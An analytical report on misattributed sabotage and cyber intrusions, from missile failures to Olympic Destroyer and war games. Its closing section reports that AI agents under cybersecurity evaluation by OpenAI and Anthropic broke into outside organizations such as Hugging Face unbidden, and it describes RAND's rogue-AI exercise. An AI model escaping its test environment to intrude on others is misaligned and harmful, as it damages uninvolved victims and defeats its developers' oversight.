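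This argument assumes a patient saboteur, but the Times described officials who took Obama's urging as encouragement to try untested technologies and who were targeting the phase of flight that Schilling thought a sensible attacker would avoid. Schilling also named foreign commercial electronics as a weak point, which is close to what the defectors said Kim suspected. South Korean authorities traced an October explosion to defective fuel conduits, according to a Yonhap report in ROK Drop's *Musudan Launcher Damaged In Failed Missile Test*, but either poor manufacturing or tampering could have caused the defect. Engineering problems are enough to explain the Musudan's record, though sabotage may have made it worse.

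North Korea moved on to other missiles. Some of its solid-fuel designs were doing better by April 2017, and that July it flew an intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14. The Arms Control Association's *Advances in North Korea’s Missile Program and What Comes Next* judged that at least two more intercontinental designs might be in development. Changing the design and the suppliers is a good response to a flaw and a fairly good one to sabotage, so Kim did not need to know which had caused the failures.

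### An American denial over Iran's Safir

On August 29, 2019, a Safir, an Iranian satellite launcher, exploded on its pad at the Imam Khomeini Space Center. It was probably Iran's third rocket failure of the year. The next day President Donald Trump tweeted that the United States "was not involved in the catastrophic accident" and wished Iran "good luck in determining what happened", RFE/RL (2019) reported. He attached a sharp photograph of the charred pad.

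Trump had been less forthcoming about North Korea. When a CBS interviewer asked him in April 2017 why its rockets kept blowing up, he said "I'd rather not discuss it", then added that perhaps they were "just not very good missiles", the Portland Press Herald reported.

A denial is evidence of innocence only if an innocent government is more likely to issue it than a guilty one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran initially saw a 40 percent chance of American sabotage, and that the United States would deny involvement half the time if innocent and a tenth of the time if guilty. By Bayes' theorem, a denial would lower the probability of sabotage to 12 percent (0.04 / 0.34). If the United States would deny involvement half the time in either case, the probability would stay at 40 percent.

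Trump's refusal to discuss North Korea gives some reason to think he would have kept quiet about a real operation. But a government that denies only what it hasn't done gives itself away whenever it declines to comment. With the same numbers, silence about the Safir would have raised Iran's suspicion from 40 percent to 55 percent. A government protecting a sabotage program therefore has to stay silent about everything, as Kissinger advised over the submarine salvage, or be ready to lie, and under either policy it can't issue a credible denial.

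A sincere denial may also be wrong. The Americans had planted faulty parts in Iran's supply chain before, so an official who had ordered no attack that week could not be sure the rocket contained no such part. Similarly, the agencies working against North Korea could not tell which of its failures they had caused and which were accidents.

The photograph could not show what had caused the accident. Experts thought it had happened during fueling, and the picture showed debris, scorch marks and the truck that had carried the rocket, all of which would have been there whatever the cause. Most of the expert commentary was about how the Americans had obtained the picture. In MPR News' *President Trump tweets sensitive surveillance image of Iran*, the analyst Ankit Panda estimated that it resolved details well under 20 centimeters across, compared with 46 for a leading commercial satellite. His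 colleague Melissa Hanham warned that releasing it could teach others how to hide. Janes reported that analysts soon traced it to a classified reconnaissance satellite. Unlike the recordings that the United States had withheld after K-129 sank, which might have helped to clear it, the secret Trump revealed in 2019 was not evidence of who was responsible.

Iran nevertheless agreed with him about the cause. An unnamed official told Reuters within a day or so that the trouble was "some technical issues". On September 2 the government's spokesman, Ali Rabiei, said Iran's experts unanimously blamed a technical error, according to CBS News' *Iran admits rocket exploded after technical malfunction*. He said the rocket had been at the test stage with no satellite on the pad, and that nobody had died. Iran International quotes him dismissing talk of sabotage as an attempt "to boast".

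If Schilling is right that diagnosing a rocket explosion takes months, four days was very little time to reach a unanimous verdict, and Rabiei was probably announcing what Iran had decided to say. Iran had reasons to prefer the accident explanation, since admitting sabotage would have meant admitting that foreigners had reached the launch pad and would have brought pressure to respond. Still, a fueling accident is quite believable in a program that kept failing, and no evidence of sabotage has become public. Trump's denial probably mattered less as evidence than as a sign that Washington would not boast about the explosion, which made it easier for Tehran to call it an accident.

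### Phobos-Grunt

Russia launched Phobos-Grunt on November 9, 2011, to collect soil from a moon of Mars. The engines that should have sent it out of Earth orbit never fired, and the spacecraft fell into the Pacific on January 15, 2012. The mission cost about five billion rubles, roughly $160 million.

Vladimir Popovkin, the head of the space agency Roscosmos, at first blamed a rushed schedule and too little money. In January he told the newspaper *Izvestia* that he did not want to accuse anyone, but that powerful technologies existed that could affect spacecraft. He pointed out that Russian craft often failed over the part of the Earth where Russia could not see them. This was the first time a senior Russian official had blamed outside interference for the space program's problems, according to *Space Head Hints West Zaps Crafts* (Krainova, 2012). Russia had lost five satellites and a cargo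 ship since December 2010, and Popovkin's predecessor had already lost his job over the failures.

The pattern Popovkin noticed can arise without sabotage. A spacecraft in low orbit spends most of each day out of range of any one country's ground stations, so most failures will happen there. Russia had enlarged its own blind spots by scrapping its tracking ships and closing ground sites. IEEE Spectrum's *Russian Probe Crash Sparks New Controversy* reports that shortly before the launch, a scientist on the program emailed amateur astronomers in South America, asking them to go outside and see whether the rocket fired on time.

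On January 17 Yuri Koptev, who led the inquiry, described a theory that an American radar had disabled the probe, perhaps unintentionally. He said engineers would test the theory by exposing similar equipment to radiation. The same day Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime minister, blamed most of the failures on poor funding in the 1990s, but added that proof of foreign influence would lead to "different conclusions" (*US may be behind Mars probe failure*, 2012). The State Department replied that it did not believe the reports and that American specialists had helped Russia try to contact the probe (*U.S. denies link to Phobos-Grunt crash*, 2012).

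The test settled the question of the radar. Electronics identical to those on the probe withstood the maximum radiation, according to Alexandrova's account of the inquiry for the Russian news agency TASS, *Phobos-Grunt's loss due to computer error, not external factors*. RIA Novosti's *Phobos Crash Test Dismisses U.S. Link* (2012) reported that Popovkin himself said on February 2 that the experiment had ruled out a link. This was much better evidence than the American denial because the Russians had tested their own equipment. The test was possible only because the suspicion was specific, and no laboratory could have tested Popovkin's original remark about "powerful technologies".

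The commission concluded that both channels of the main computer had restarted at once. According to its public summary, the most probable cause was charged particles from space striking foreign-made chips that nobody had qualified for space. Oberg's *Open issues with the official Phobos-Grunt accident report* quotes Steven McClure, who leads work on radiation effects at a NASA laboratory, as calling this "pretty unlikely". Leaked findings from the group that studied the control system pointed to a design error and a lack of ground testing. The space historian Zak notes that the computer had been running at more than 90 percent of its capacity, which could have made it crash. He sees the cosmic-ray explanation as part of a long Russian habit of blaming outside causes for lost spacecraft. If he is right, the officials switched from blaming an American cause to blaming a natural one and still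 avoided most of the embarrassment.

A wrong diagnosis could also have led to the wrong repairs. Scientific American's *Controversy Surrounds Russia's Claim that Cosmic Rays Caused Mars Mission Failure* describes the official response as more controls, more committees and, where justified, more punishments, none of which would help if the software was at fault. Popovkin's planned relay satellites were a better idea because they would let Russia monitor its spacecraft throughout their orbits around the Earth.

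### The hole in the Soyuz

In late August 2018, air began leaking from the International Space Station through a hole about two millimeters wide in a docked Russian Soyuz capsule. According to Fortune (2018), Rogozin, who by then headed Roscosmos, said somebody with a "wavering hand" had drilled it after several attempts, and he could not rule out sabotage. In October he said investigators had excluded a manufacturing error and were considering "deliberate interference in space". NASA (2018) answered that excluding a manufacturing defect "does not necessarily mean the hole was created intentionally". The station's commander, American astronaut Drew Feustel, said the crew had nothing to do with it.

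Cosmonauts took samples from the hole, and the damaged module later burned up. In September 2019 Rogozin told students that "it is clear to us what happened, but we won't tell you anything", according to TASS's *Roscosmos chief reluctant to reveal what caused hole in Soyuz spacecraft*.

His silence left the subject to anonymous sources, who contradicted each other. One told TASS that somebody could have made the hole before launch and plugged it with a sealant, which dried out after two months in space. Another, in TASS's *Hole in Soyuz MS-09 spacecraft drilled by someone unfamiliar with its design* (2021), said that the marks of a bouncing drill suggested weightlessness, and that a capsule damaged on Earth would have failed its vacuum test. Both of the second source's arguments are weak, since a technician's drill can also slip on Earth, and a plugged hole might well have passed the test.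 Technicians had accidentally drilled through hulls in the past, though inspectors caught those errors before launch.

Russian newspapers went further and suggested that the American astronaut Serena Auñón-Chancellor had drilled the hole because she wanted to go home. NASA had records of where its astronauts were before and when the leak began, and none had been near the Russian compartment. Engadget's *Russia may press criminal charges in 2018 ISS pressure leak incident* reports that NASA gave Russia these records in 2018. Unlike Trump's photograph, the records were direct evidence about who could have drilled the hole. But they would not rule out someone who had drilled and plugged it weeks earlier, and the Russians had to trust NASA's record-keeping. Roscosmos sent its findings to law enforcement in November 2021 but has published no official cause.

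### Why suspicion stopped short of retaliation

A failed missile test destroys a missile that its owners were prepared to lose and can replace. Iran said the Safir explosion killed nobody, and the leak never put the station's crew in immediate danger. The leaders of the three countries did not have to answer for deaths like the 266 on the *Maine*.

Suspicion of sabotage was also more useful at home than abroad. If the defectors' story is true, Kim used it to frighten the people who built his missiles, which required no proof and did not risk war. Popovkin's hint gave an excuse to an agency whose last chief had lost his job over failures. Rogozin's "different conclusions" depended on proof that never came, so he could drop the matter without withdrawing an accusation. Russia also had reason to avoid an open accusation, because it shared a space station with the country it was hinting at and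 had just asked that country for help in reaching the probe.

Fear of looking weak probably restrained North Korea and Iran as well. To accuse the United States of sabotaging a missile, Kim would have had to draw attention to failures he preferred not to publicize and admit that an enemy could tamper with his most important weapons. The UN Security Council had banned the tests, so he could expect little sympathy. This fear can't fully explain Iran's restraint, because a year later it blamed Israel for the fire at Natanz.

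North Korea may have retaliated for the Musudan failures without anyone recognizing it. No document about the Musudan like the leaked NSA paper on Iran's bank attacks has become public. North Korea had the means to retaliate, since it destroyed about 70 percent of the computing systems at Sony Pictures in 2014, but that attack came before the Musudan's first test and so cannot have been revenge for the missile's failures.

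## Cyber intrusions blamed on the wrong party

The owners of a hacked network often know that someone interfered with it and have to work out who, whereas the owners of a failed missile have to decide whether anyone interfered at all. Hackers are hard to identify because they work through a chain of other people's computers, and the last address in the chain may belong to someone uninvolved. In 1998 American officials suspected Iraq of intrusions that teenagers had carried out. In 2018 Russian military hackers tried to make an attack on the Winter Olympics look North Korean.

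### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, which had expelled American weapons inspectors the previous October and closed three sites to inspection in January. By February 6 it was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. On February 3 the Air Force's computer emergency team had told the FBI that someone was breaking into military networks. The investigation became known as Solar Sunrise.

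Officials suspected Baghdad partly because the intruders were systematically targeting Defense Department computers as the troops deployed, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Investigators had also traced part of the intruders' route to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The networks were unclassified, but they handled logistics and administration, so an enemy who wanted to slow the deployment might well have chosen them. Baliga and colleagues write that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where it found only a room full of servers that the intruders had passed through.

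Other evidence suggested that the intruders were amateurs. They used a known flaw in a common operating system, and the technique had been circulating for about a year, according to a memorandum from the FBI's director to the attorney general, Freeh (1998), *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC*. A government could have used it, but so could many other people. The intruders had also broken into computers at Harvard and Notre Dame, though nobody suspected the universities of being responsible. The timing was not much of a coincidence either, because some hackers were bound to be active during any crisis. A year later, the Pentagon was detecting 80 to 100 possible hacking events a day.

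The FBI obtained a court order to intercept the intruders' data. On February 25 agents searched the homes of two juveniles in California. Both confessed and told the agents about an accomplice in Israel, Ehud Tenebaum, who called himself "The Analyzer". Israel put him under house arrest in March.

Later accounts disagree about who the hackers were. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton 2020) describes them as teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States, while Baliga and colleagues put the two Americans in San Francisco. Freeh's memorandum, written within a month of the search, lists two juveniles in California and one person in Israel. Vatis, the head of the FBI's infrastructure protection center, placed the two juveniles in Cloverdale, California, and spoke of "several individuals in Israel" in his Senate testimony the following year, *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment* (1999).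 The two FBI accounts therefore support two Californians and at least one person in Israel, and neither includes a Canadian. Vatis also said the hackers entered more than 500 computer systems, including at least 200 belonging to the military.

The police led the investigation, which took about three weeks. In earlier testimony, Vatis (1998, *National Infrastructure Protection*) explained that at the outset nobody can usually tell whether an intrusion is vandalism, crime, spying or the start of a military attack, so law enforcement has to respond first. Having the police in charge probably helped in February 1998, because agents had to give a judge specific facts to get a warrant, and a general suspicion of Iraq would not have been enough. The same legal requirements slowed the agents as they traced the intruders from one computer to the next.

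The United States was also lucky in its timing. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reached an agreement with Iraq on February 23, and the bombing did not go ahead. If the bombing had started in mid-February, Iraq would have looked even guiltier, and officials might have seen less need to check whether it was responsible.

John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called the intrusions the most "organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had yet seen. He said in FRONTLINE's *John Hamre* (2003) that such attacks had looked more serious than they were because the Pentagon could monitor its own systems only in basic ways. But he also said that the wider political situation was an important indication of whether a computer failure was an attack. The political situation is a reasonable place to start, and it also led officials to suspect Iraq.

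### Olympic Destroyer

On February 9, 2018, hackers attacked the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. Their malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, knocked out the Games' website and wireless network. American authorities say the attackers were from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion. Baliga and colleagues note that North Korea was already highly suspect because of its attack on Sony Pictures. Its motive was less obvious, since athletes from the two Koreas had marched into the stadium together that evening. Russia had a clearer motive, because Olympic officials had barred its athletes from competing under their own flag over doping.

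The strongest clue against North Korea was a hidden record in the Olympic Destroyer software. Microsoft's programming tools leave such a record in each program, listing the tool versions that built it, and this one exactly matched the record in a program by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the Russian security firm Kaspersky then compared the record with the rest of the code and found that it described tools that could not have built the program. Somebody had copied it from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky published this on March 8, four weeks after the attack. The firm had no patriotic reason to invent the finding, since the false evidence had protected Russia, but the finding did not show who had forged the record.

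About two weeks after the ceremony, American intelligence officials anonymously blamed Russia's GRU in the press. South Korea could have read that accusation two weeks before there was public evidence that the clue pointing to North Korea was fake. The Justice Department did not charge GRU officers until October 2020.

A state can also pose as an individual. In June 2016 a security firm blamed Russian intelligence for breaking into the Democratic National Committee's servers. The next day a hacker called Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be a Romanian working alone, took credit. American authorities later identified Guccifer 2.0 as a cover for Russian agencies. An accident may also look like the work of a state. In 2008 the Defense Department found a worm in its networks, and the leading theory was that a foreign intelligence service, probably Russian, had planted it on a USB drive. The department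 banned such drives for years. Other analysts thought the worm was crude enough to have arrived by accident.

### Why one attacker gives cover to others

North Korea's reputation made it useful to Russia, and the model by Baliga and colleagues explains why this happens in general. In the model, a defender faces several possible attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which represents everything it can learn about what happened, including the route, the code and the choice of target. The signal may suggest the wrong attacker, an attack when there was none, or nothing at all.

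The defender wants to punish only the guilty. It gains y from punishing the right attacker and y − 1 from punishing an innocent suspect. If it thinks a suspect is guilty with probability β, retaliation is worthwhile when y is greater than 1 − β. A defender with a y of 0.4 therefore retaliates only if it is more than 60 percent sure. Each potential attacker attacks if its gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation.

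Suppose two possible attackers, Red and Blue, have equal opportunities. There are no false alarms, and the evidence points to the right attacker 70 percent of the time and the wrong one 30 percent of the time. The table shows how sure the defender can be that Blue is guilty when the evidence points to Blue.

| Share of opportunities Red uses | Share Blue uses | Probability that Blue is guilty | Does the defender punish Blue? |
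|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 70% | Yes |
| 60% | 20% | 44% | No |
| 60% | 39% | 60% | Borderline |

In the top row, the defender punishes Blue whenever the evidence points to it. Red then becomes more aggressive, so many of the attacks that look like Blue's are now Red's. Blue's behavior and the quality of the forensic methods have not changed, but the defender can no longer be sure enough to punish Blue. Blue can almost double its rate of attack before it risks punishment again.

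Baliga and colleagues conclude that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as often as before. They use this to criticize the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy for focusing on Russia and China, since a state that blames its most aggressive rivals for everything leaves the others free to attack. In an extension of the model where one attacker can imitate the others, it tends to imitate one that is aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because an attack that appears to come from such a state is more believable. North Korea after the Sony attack fits that description fairly well.

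In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. First, each alarm becomes better evidence. Suppose a single suspect attacks in one month out of ten, and the defender detects 70 percent of its attacks. If false alarms occur in 10 percent of the months without an attack, an alarm means a 44 percent chance of an attack. If they occur in only 2 percent of those months, the chance is 80 percent, high enough for the defender to act. Second, a state that is punished for accidents it did not cause gains less by behaving well. Fewer false alarms widen the difference between how the defender treats it when it attacks and when it does not. A government that is careful not to blame a rival for its own engineering failures therefore gives the rival a better reason not to sabotage it.

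Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender can't tell who carried them out. In an example from the paper, a defender faces two potential attackers, Red and Blue, and retaliates only if it is at least 75 percent sure who is responsible. It misses a third of Red's attacks, and the rest leave evidence that usually comes from Red but sometimes from Blue. A second kind of evidence comes only from Blue. The defender is sure enough to retaliate on either kind, and that threat limits Red to attacking at 80 percent of its opportunities and Blue to attacking at half.

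Then the defender improves its sensors and detects all of Red's attacks, but the newly detected ones leave the evidence that used to identify Blue. The probability that Blue is responsible for an attack with that evidence falls from 100 to 38 percent, so the defender stops punishing Blue. Blue now attacks at every opportunity, which also makes it a more plausible culprit for the other kind of attack. The probability that Red is responsible for that kind falls from 76 to 62 percent, so the defender stops punishing Red as well. Both now attack whenever they can, and the defender is worse off than it was with the weaker sensors.

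Waiting for certainty can also weaken deterrence. In another of the paper's examples, the attack rate rises from one in four opportunities to one in three after a defender becomes able to prove guilt in a quarter of attacks. Those attacks no longer produce ambiguous signals, so an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm, and the defender retaliates less often when it sees one. These results assume that attackers know roughly how good the defender's information is. If they don't, better information can only help the defender.

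The model is less useful for predicting escalation because the game ends before an innocent state punished by mistake can hit back. The defender loses 1 unit of payoff, however angry or frightened that state may be. The model also treats every retaliation as equally damaging until a later section adds a second weapon, whereas governments choose between responses as different as expelling diplomats and firing missiles.

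### When the computers control nuclear weapons

Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers the worst case, a mistake involving the computers that nuclear-armed states rely on to detect an incoming attack, pass on orders and communicate with their forces. If a state's leaders wrongly believed that an enemy was disabling these systems, they might fear losing the ability to retaliate, and so might threaten or use nuclear weapons while they still could.

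Acton argues that, in a crisis, a state that already feared a cyberattack might blame one for a malfunction actually caused by bad design or aging parts. The operators, like the engineers of a failed program, might be especially tempted to blame an attack if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. Acton also cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who interviewed officers during the Cold War and found that they tended to regard a communications blackout as an attack. Acton notes that such blackouts are now far less likely.

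A false alarm about a cyberattack can also last longer than one about missiles. When an early-warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles, the error becomes clear once they fail to arrive. No such event corrects a false belief about hidden software, since a skilled attacker would leave no sign. Acton points out that a state could therefore become convinced it was under attack just because it believed its opponent was highly capable. The false readings that Stuxnet sent to the control room at Natanz would give any government some reason to suspect an attack it could not detect.

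Real intrusions can mislead a state as well. It may find spying software in its nuclear networks and be unable to tell quickly whether the software can also do damage. Malware intended for conventional military computers may spread to nuclear ones, because many states use the same missiles, aircraft or communications for nuclear and conventional missions. In either case the state would misjudge the intruder's purpose even though it had identified the intruder correctly.

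A third party's intrusion is worse, because the state would also be wrong about who was responsible. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear networks. If the United States found malware there during a confrontation with one of them, it might not have time to work out which one had planted it, and Acton thinks it might feel forced to assume that its opponent had. His example is Solar Sunrise, when Washington wrongly "assumed", in the word of the White House official Richard Clarke, that Iraq was to blame. If the United States had made the same mistake about Russia, it would have accused a country that could destroy it.

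### Catalytic escalation

Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party, deliberately or not, sets off escalation between two states. The idea comes from Cold War strategists' writing on "catalytic war", the subject of Kobe (1962), *A theory of catalytic war*. Acton describes one version, in which China would fire nuclear weapons at one or both superpowers, probably from submarines, hoping that each would blame the other and they would destroy one another. He calls this fear "clearly absurd" because a nuclear war would have been a disaster for China even as a bystander.

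Others also doubted that such a war could start easily. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a Cold War essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that nuclear accidents are easier to imagine than the steps by which one would lead to war. It notes that Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* avoids this difficulty by revealing how the war began only after it is over.

Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology has made catalytic nuclear war more plausible, because a terrorist group or a small state could now trigger a crisis without having a nuclear weapon. A shorter version of his argument, Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, opens with a false news report from 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister replied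 on Twitter that his country had them too. Israel's defense ministry said the report was fictitious, and the matter ended there.

But that mistake was easy to correct because Israel was denying a supposedly public statement, and anyone could check whether it had made one. A state that denies planting software in another state's early-warning system has no similar public record that others can check. Pakistan was also not confronting Israel at the time.

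Johnson worries mainly about third parties that want to start a war. Acton thinks an accident is more likely, since a state spying only for its own purposes could unintentionally cause a crisis between two others. His scenario seems more convincing because it requires only what intelligence agencies already do. The Olympic attack falls somewhere between the two. The Russians deliberately cast suspicion on North Korea, but as far as anyone knows they did so to escape blame, and a quarrel between the Koreas would have been a side effect.

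### Why cyber incidents have rarely escalated

Uncertainty can also hold a victim back. Acton acknowledges that a state that knows it may have the wrong culprit might respond less forcefully, and in the model a defender that isn't sure enough doesn't retaliate at all. Something like this happened with Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into Defense Department and research computers that came soon after Solar Sunrise. The intruders were far more skilled than the teenagers and took huge amounts of information. Hamre told FRONTLINE that officials could trace the attacks in a certain direction, but the apparent source might have been a front. Officials did not establish who was responsible while he was in office, and the Pentagon responded by tightening its security.

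Studies of larger numbers of cases also suggest restraint. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness looked for cyber incidents between 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found them in only 20 pairs. The incidents were generally limited. In survey experiments, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for other attacks they thought equally damaging. Israel did bomb a building over Hamas's hacking in 2019, but it was already fighting Hamas.

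This evidence is less reassuring about misattribution. Researchers can only count an incident between two rivals if they know who carried it out, so their data are least informative about cases in which the victim blamed the wrong party. Most of the known incidents also did little lasting damage, and no publicly known incident has disabled a state's nuclear command system during a crisis.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran has so far followed the same pattern, with bombing preceding the cyberattacks. On March 11, less than two weeks after the first American bombs fell, hackers linked to Iran appear to have wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical equipment company, Lawfare reported. By late July, analysts also suspected Iranian hackers of attacks on American water systems, because the methods resembled those of a group that Washington says Tehran controls.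 American authorities had still not formally established Iran's responsibility as a Senate hearing approached in early August, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress. Because the war had begun for other reasons, these attacks can't show whether a wrongly attributed one could start a war between states at peace.

The victims in these cases mostly had time to investigate. The FBI needed about three weeks to find the teenagers, and Kaspersky took four to expose the forged record in Olympic Destroyer. Acton doubts that leaders would have that long if their nuclear systems were failing during a confrontation. A single intrusion might also look like the start of an attempt to disarm them completely, whereas a Chinese strike in the old catalytic scenario could only have been limited.

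Acton wants any cyber operation against another state's nuclear systems to require the approval of the head of government, and he wants states to agree not to carry out such operations. He cites a 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Three years later, American counterintelligence officials judged that Chinese hacking had fallen. An agreement on nuclear systems would be harder to enforce. Acton expects states to keep it for fear that the victim of a violation would respond in kind, but that works only if the victim can identify the violator. If a third country broke into American nuclear networks, it would look as though Russia or China had broken its promise, and the United States might retaliate against a state that had kept it.

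## When the intruder is an AI that no government sent

The teenagers behind Solar Sunrise and the Russian officers behind Olympic Destroyer knew they were attacking somebody. In 2026, AI models under test broke into the systems of companies that nobody had told them to attack, and some developers did not notice for months. An intrusion like this could set off catalytic escalation between two states without any third party intending it or knowing about it. In 2025, RAND, an American research institute, had officials and analysts work through a much deadlier scenario of this kind.

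### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first half of the game, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide, but nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking control of factories. They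 don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

Before they knew this, the players in all four runs argued over who was responsible. They considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI, among others, and wanted a different response to each. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and responded forcefully, partly to keep China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They recognized that the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

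The players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered. But they said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive action. This is worrying because a state that can't identify its attacker usually can't predict the next attack either. Smith and colleagues don't report any votes, so it is unclear how many players would have acted against China in the first week.

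Once they learned that AI agents were the cause, players in every run wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players in every run also agreed that cooperation with China, which they had suspected a week earlier in game time, was vital. Players can reverse course without consequences, but a real government that had already sent ships toward Taiwan would have had to ask for help from a country it had just threatened.

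The players wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. The channel would probably be most useful in the first week, when China is still a suspect and could show that it is under attack too, but American officials would also be least inclined to believe China then.

The players also lacked ways to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need the companies' help. This is sensible, but the company best able to recognize the AI might be the one that built it. The players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. If China had done nothing, it could see those measures as preparations to retaliate.

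RAND counted 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts among the 50 participants. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials, and the third had one official among twelve players. Nobody played China, so the exercises show what some Americans might do but not how Beijing would interpret those actions.

The game's design also made the right answer easier to find. RAND presented the first half as a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can), and it had chosen many players for their interest in AI policy. The players therefore had a rogue AI among their suspects from the start. Real officials might not consider one, just as the missile's owners in the earlier example did not consider a design flaw.

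### Cyber war games with a state as the suspect

In September 2025 CSIS published *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, which reports the results of three games. In each game, players with the same kind of cabinet roles faced a deadly cyberattack, but the suspect and the level of certainty differed. At the end the players were asked whether the United States was at war.

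| Suspect | Attack | Deaths | Confidence in the attribution | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power grid, in winter | A few, indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Chicago's drinking water, during a blockade of Taiwan | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

Harding and colleagues found that greater doubt about whether a government was responsible made players' responses slower and more tentative. In the Russia game, one private security firm blamed Moscow, another blamed activist hackers, and the National Security Agency had reached no conclusion. One player complained that they were "not sure who to impose costs against." The group discussed limited steps, such as sending a carrier group to the region or more troops to Poland, but one player objected that even these could lead to a miscalculation. Some players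 wanted to be able to back down if the attackers turned out to be criminals.

Another player in the Russia game was willing to act despite the doubt, saying, "We should be willing to jump the gun," because a long wait might encourage Moscow to attack again. In the China game, the blockade of Taiwan seemed to make players less likely to question who had poisoned the water, although the intelligence agencies had low confidence in their answer. In 1998, American officials similarly suspected Iraq partly because they were about to bomb it.

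These results are weak evidence about the effect of doubt by itself. The Iran game had the most deaths, the clearest attribution and the weakest opponent, so any of the three could explain why its players immediately called for military strikes. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and would like to run 30 to 40 more games to separate the causes.

The written scenarios also made the suspected state guilty in all three games. Any player who hesitated was slow to punish the right country, which makes caution look like a weakness. RAND's exercise is more useful on this point because China was innocent.

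The two groups of players also differed on whether the attacker's intent mattered. RAND's players wanted to know whether an AI had attacked by accident. The CSIS players did not ask about intent, and when the organizers raised it, most said it didn't matter. If real officials thought as the CSIS players did, a government whose AI had escaped and killed people abroad could not expect to gain much by saying that it had never ordered an attack.

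### What the victims knew in 2026

Models that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, over the weekend of July 11. Hugging Face detected the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company wrote that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model the agent used or who was running it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and named no state as a suspect. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published before the source was known, mentioned state hackers only as a general threat.

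OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a security alert two days later led its staff to investigate what its models had been doing. On July 20 they found signs of a link, and the two companies confirmed that their evidence matched. OpenAI announced this the next day. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking until after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

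Hugging Face worked out what kind of attacker it was facing much sooner than it learned who was responsible. AI tools helped it analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands, so it ran an open model from a Chinese company on its own computers. RAND's players wanted this sort of rapid analysis, but an American government that suspected China might be reluctant to rely on a Chinese model.

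The data the intruder looked at was another clue. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said it had been browsing cybersecurity data and not looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. That is evidence against an ordinary thief, but much weaker evidence against a spy, who might well want the same data.

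In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May, which the earlier account had left out.

By contrast, the organizations that Anthropic's models entered did not know that anything had happened. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for cases where its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models had entered the systems of three organizations, with the earliest cases in April. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had contacted by the time of the report had detected the activity. The search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, while collecting material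 for METR, an independent evaluator.

| Whose models | When they got in | What the victims thought | How long until the source was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | An AI agent, owner unknown | About ten days |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April or later | Two had noticed nothing; the third is not on record | Up to four months |
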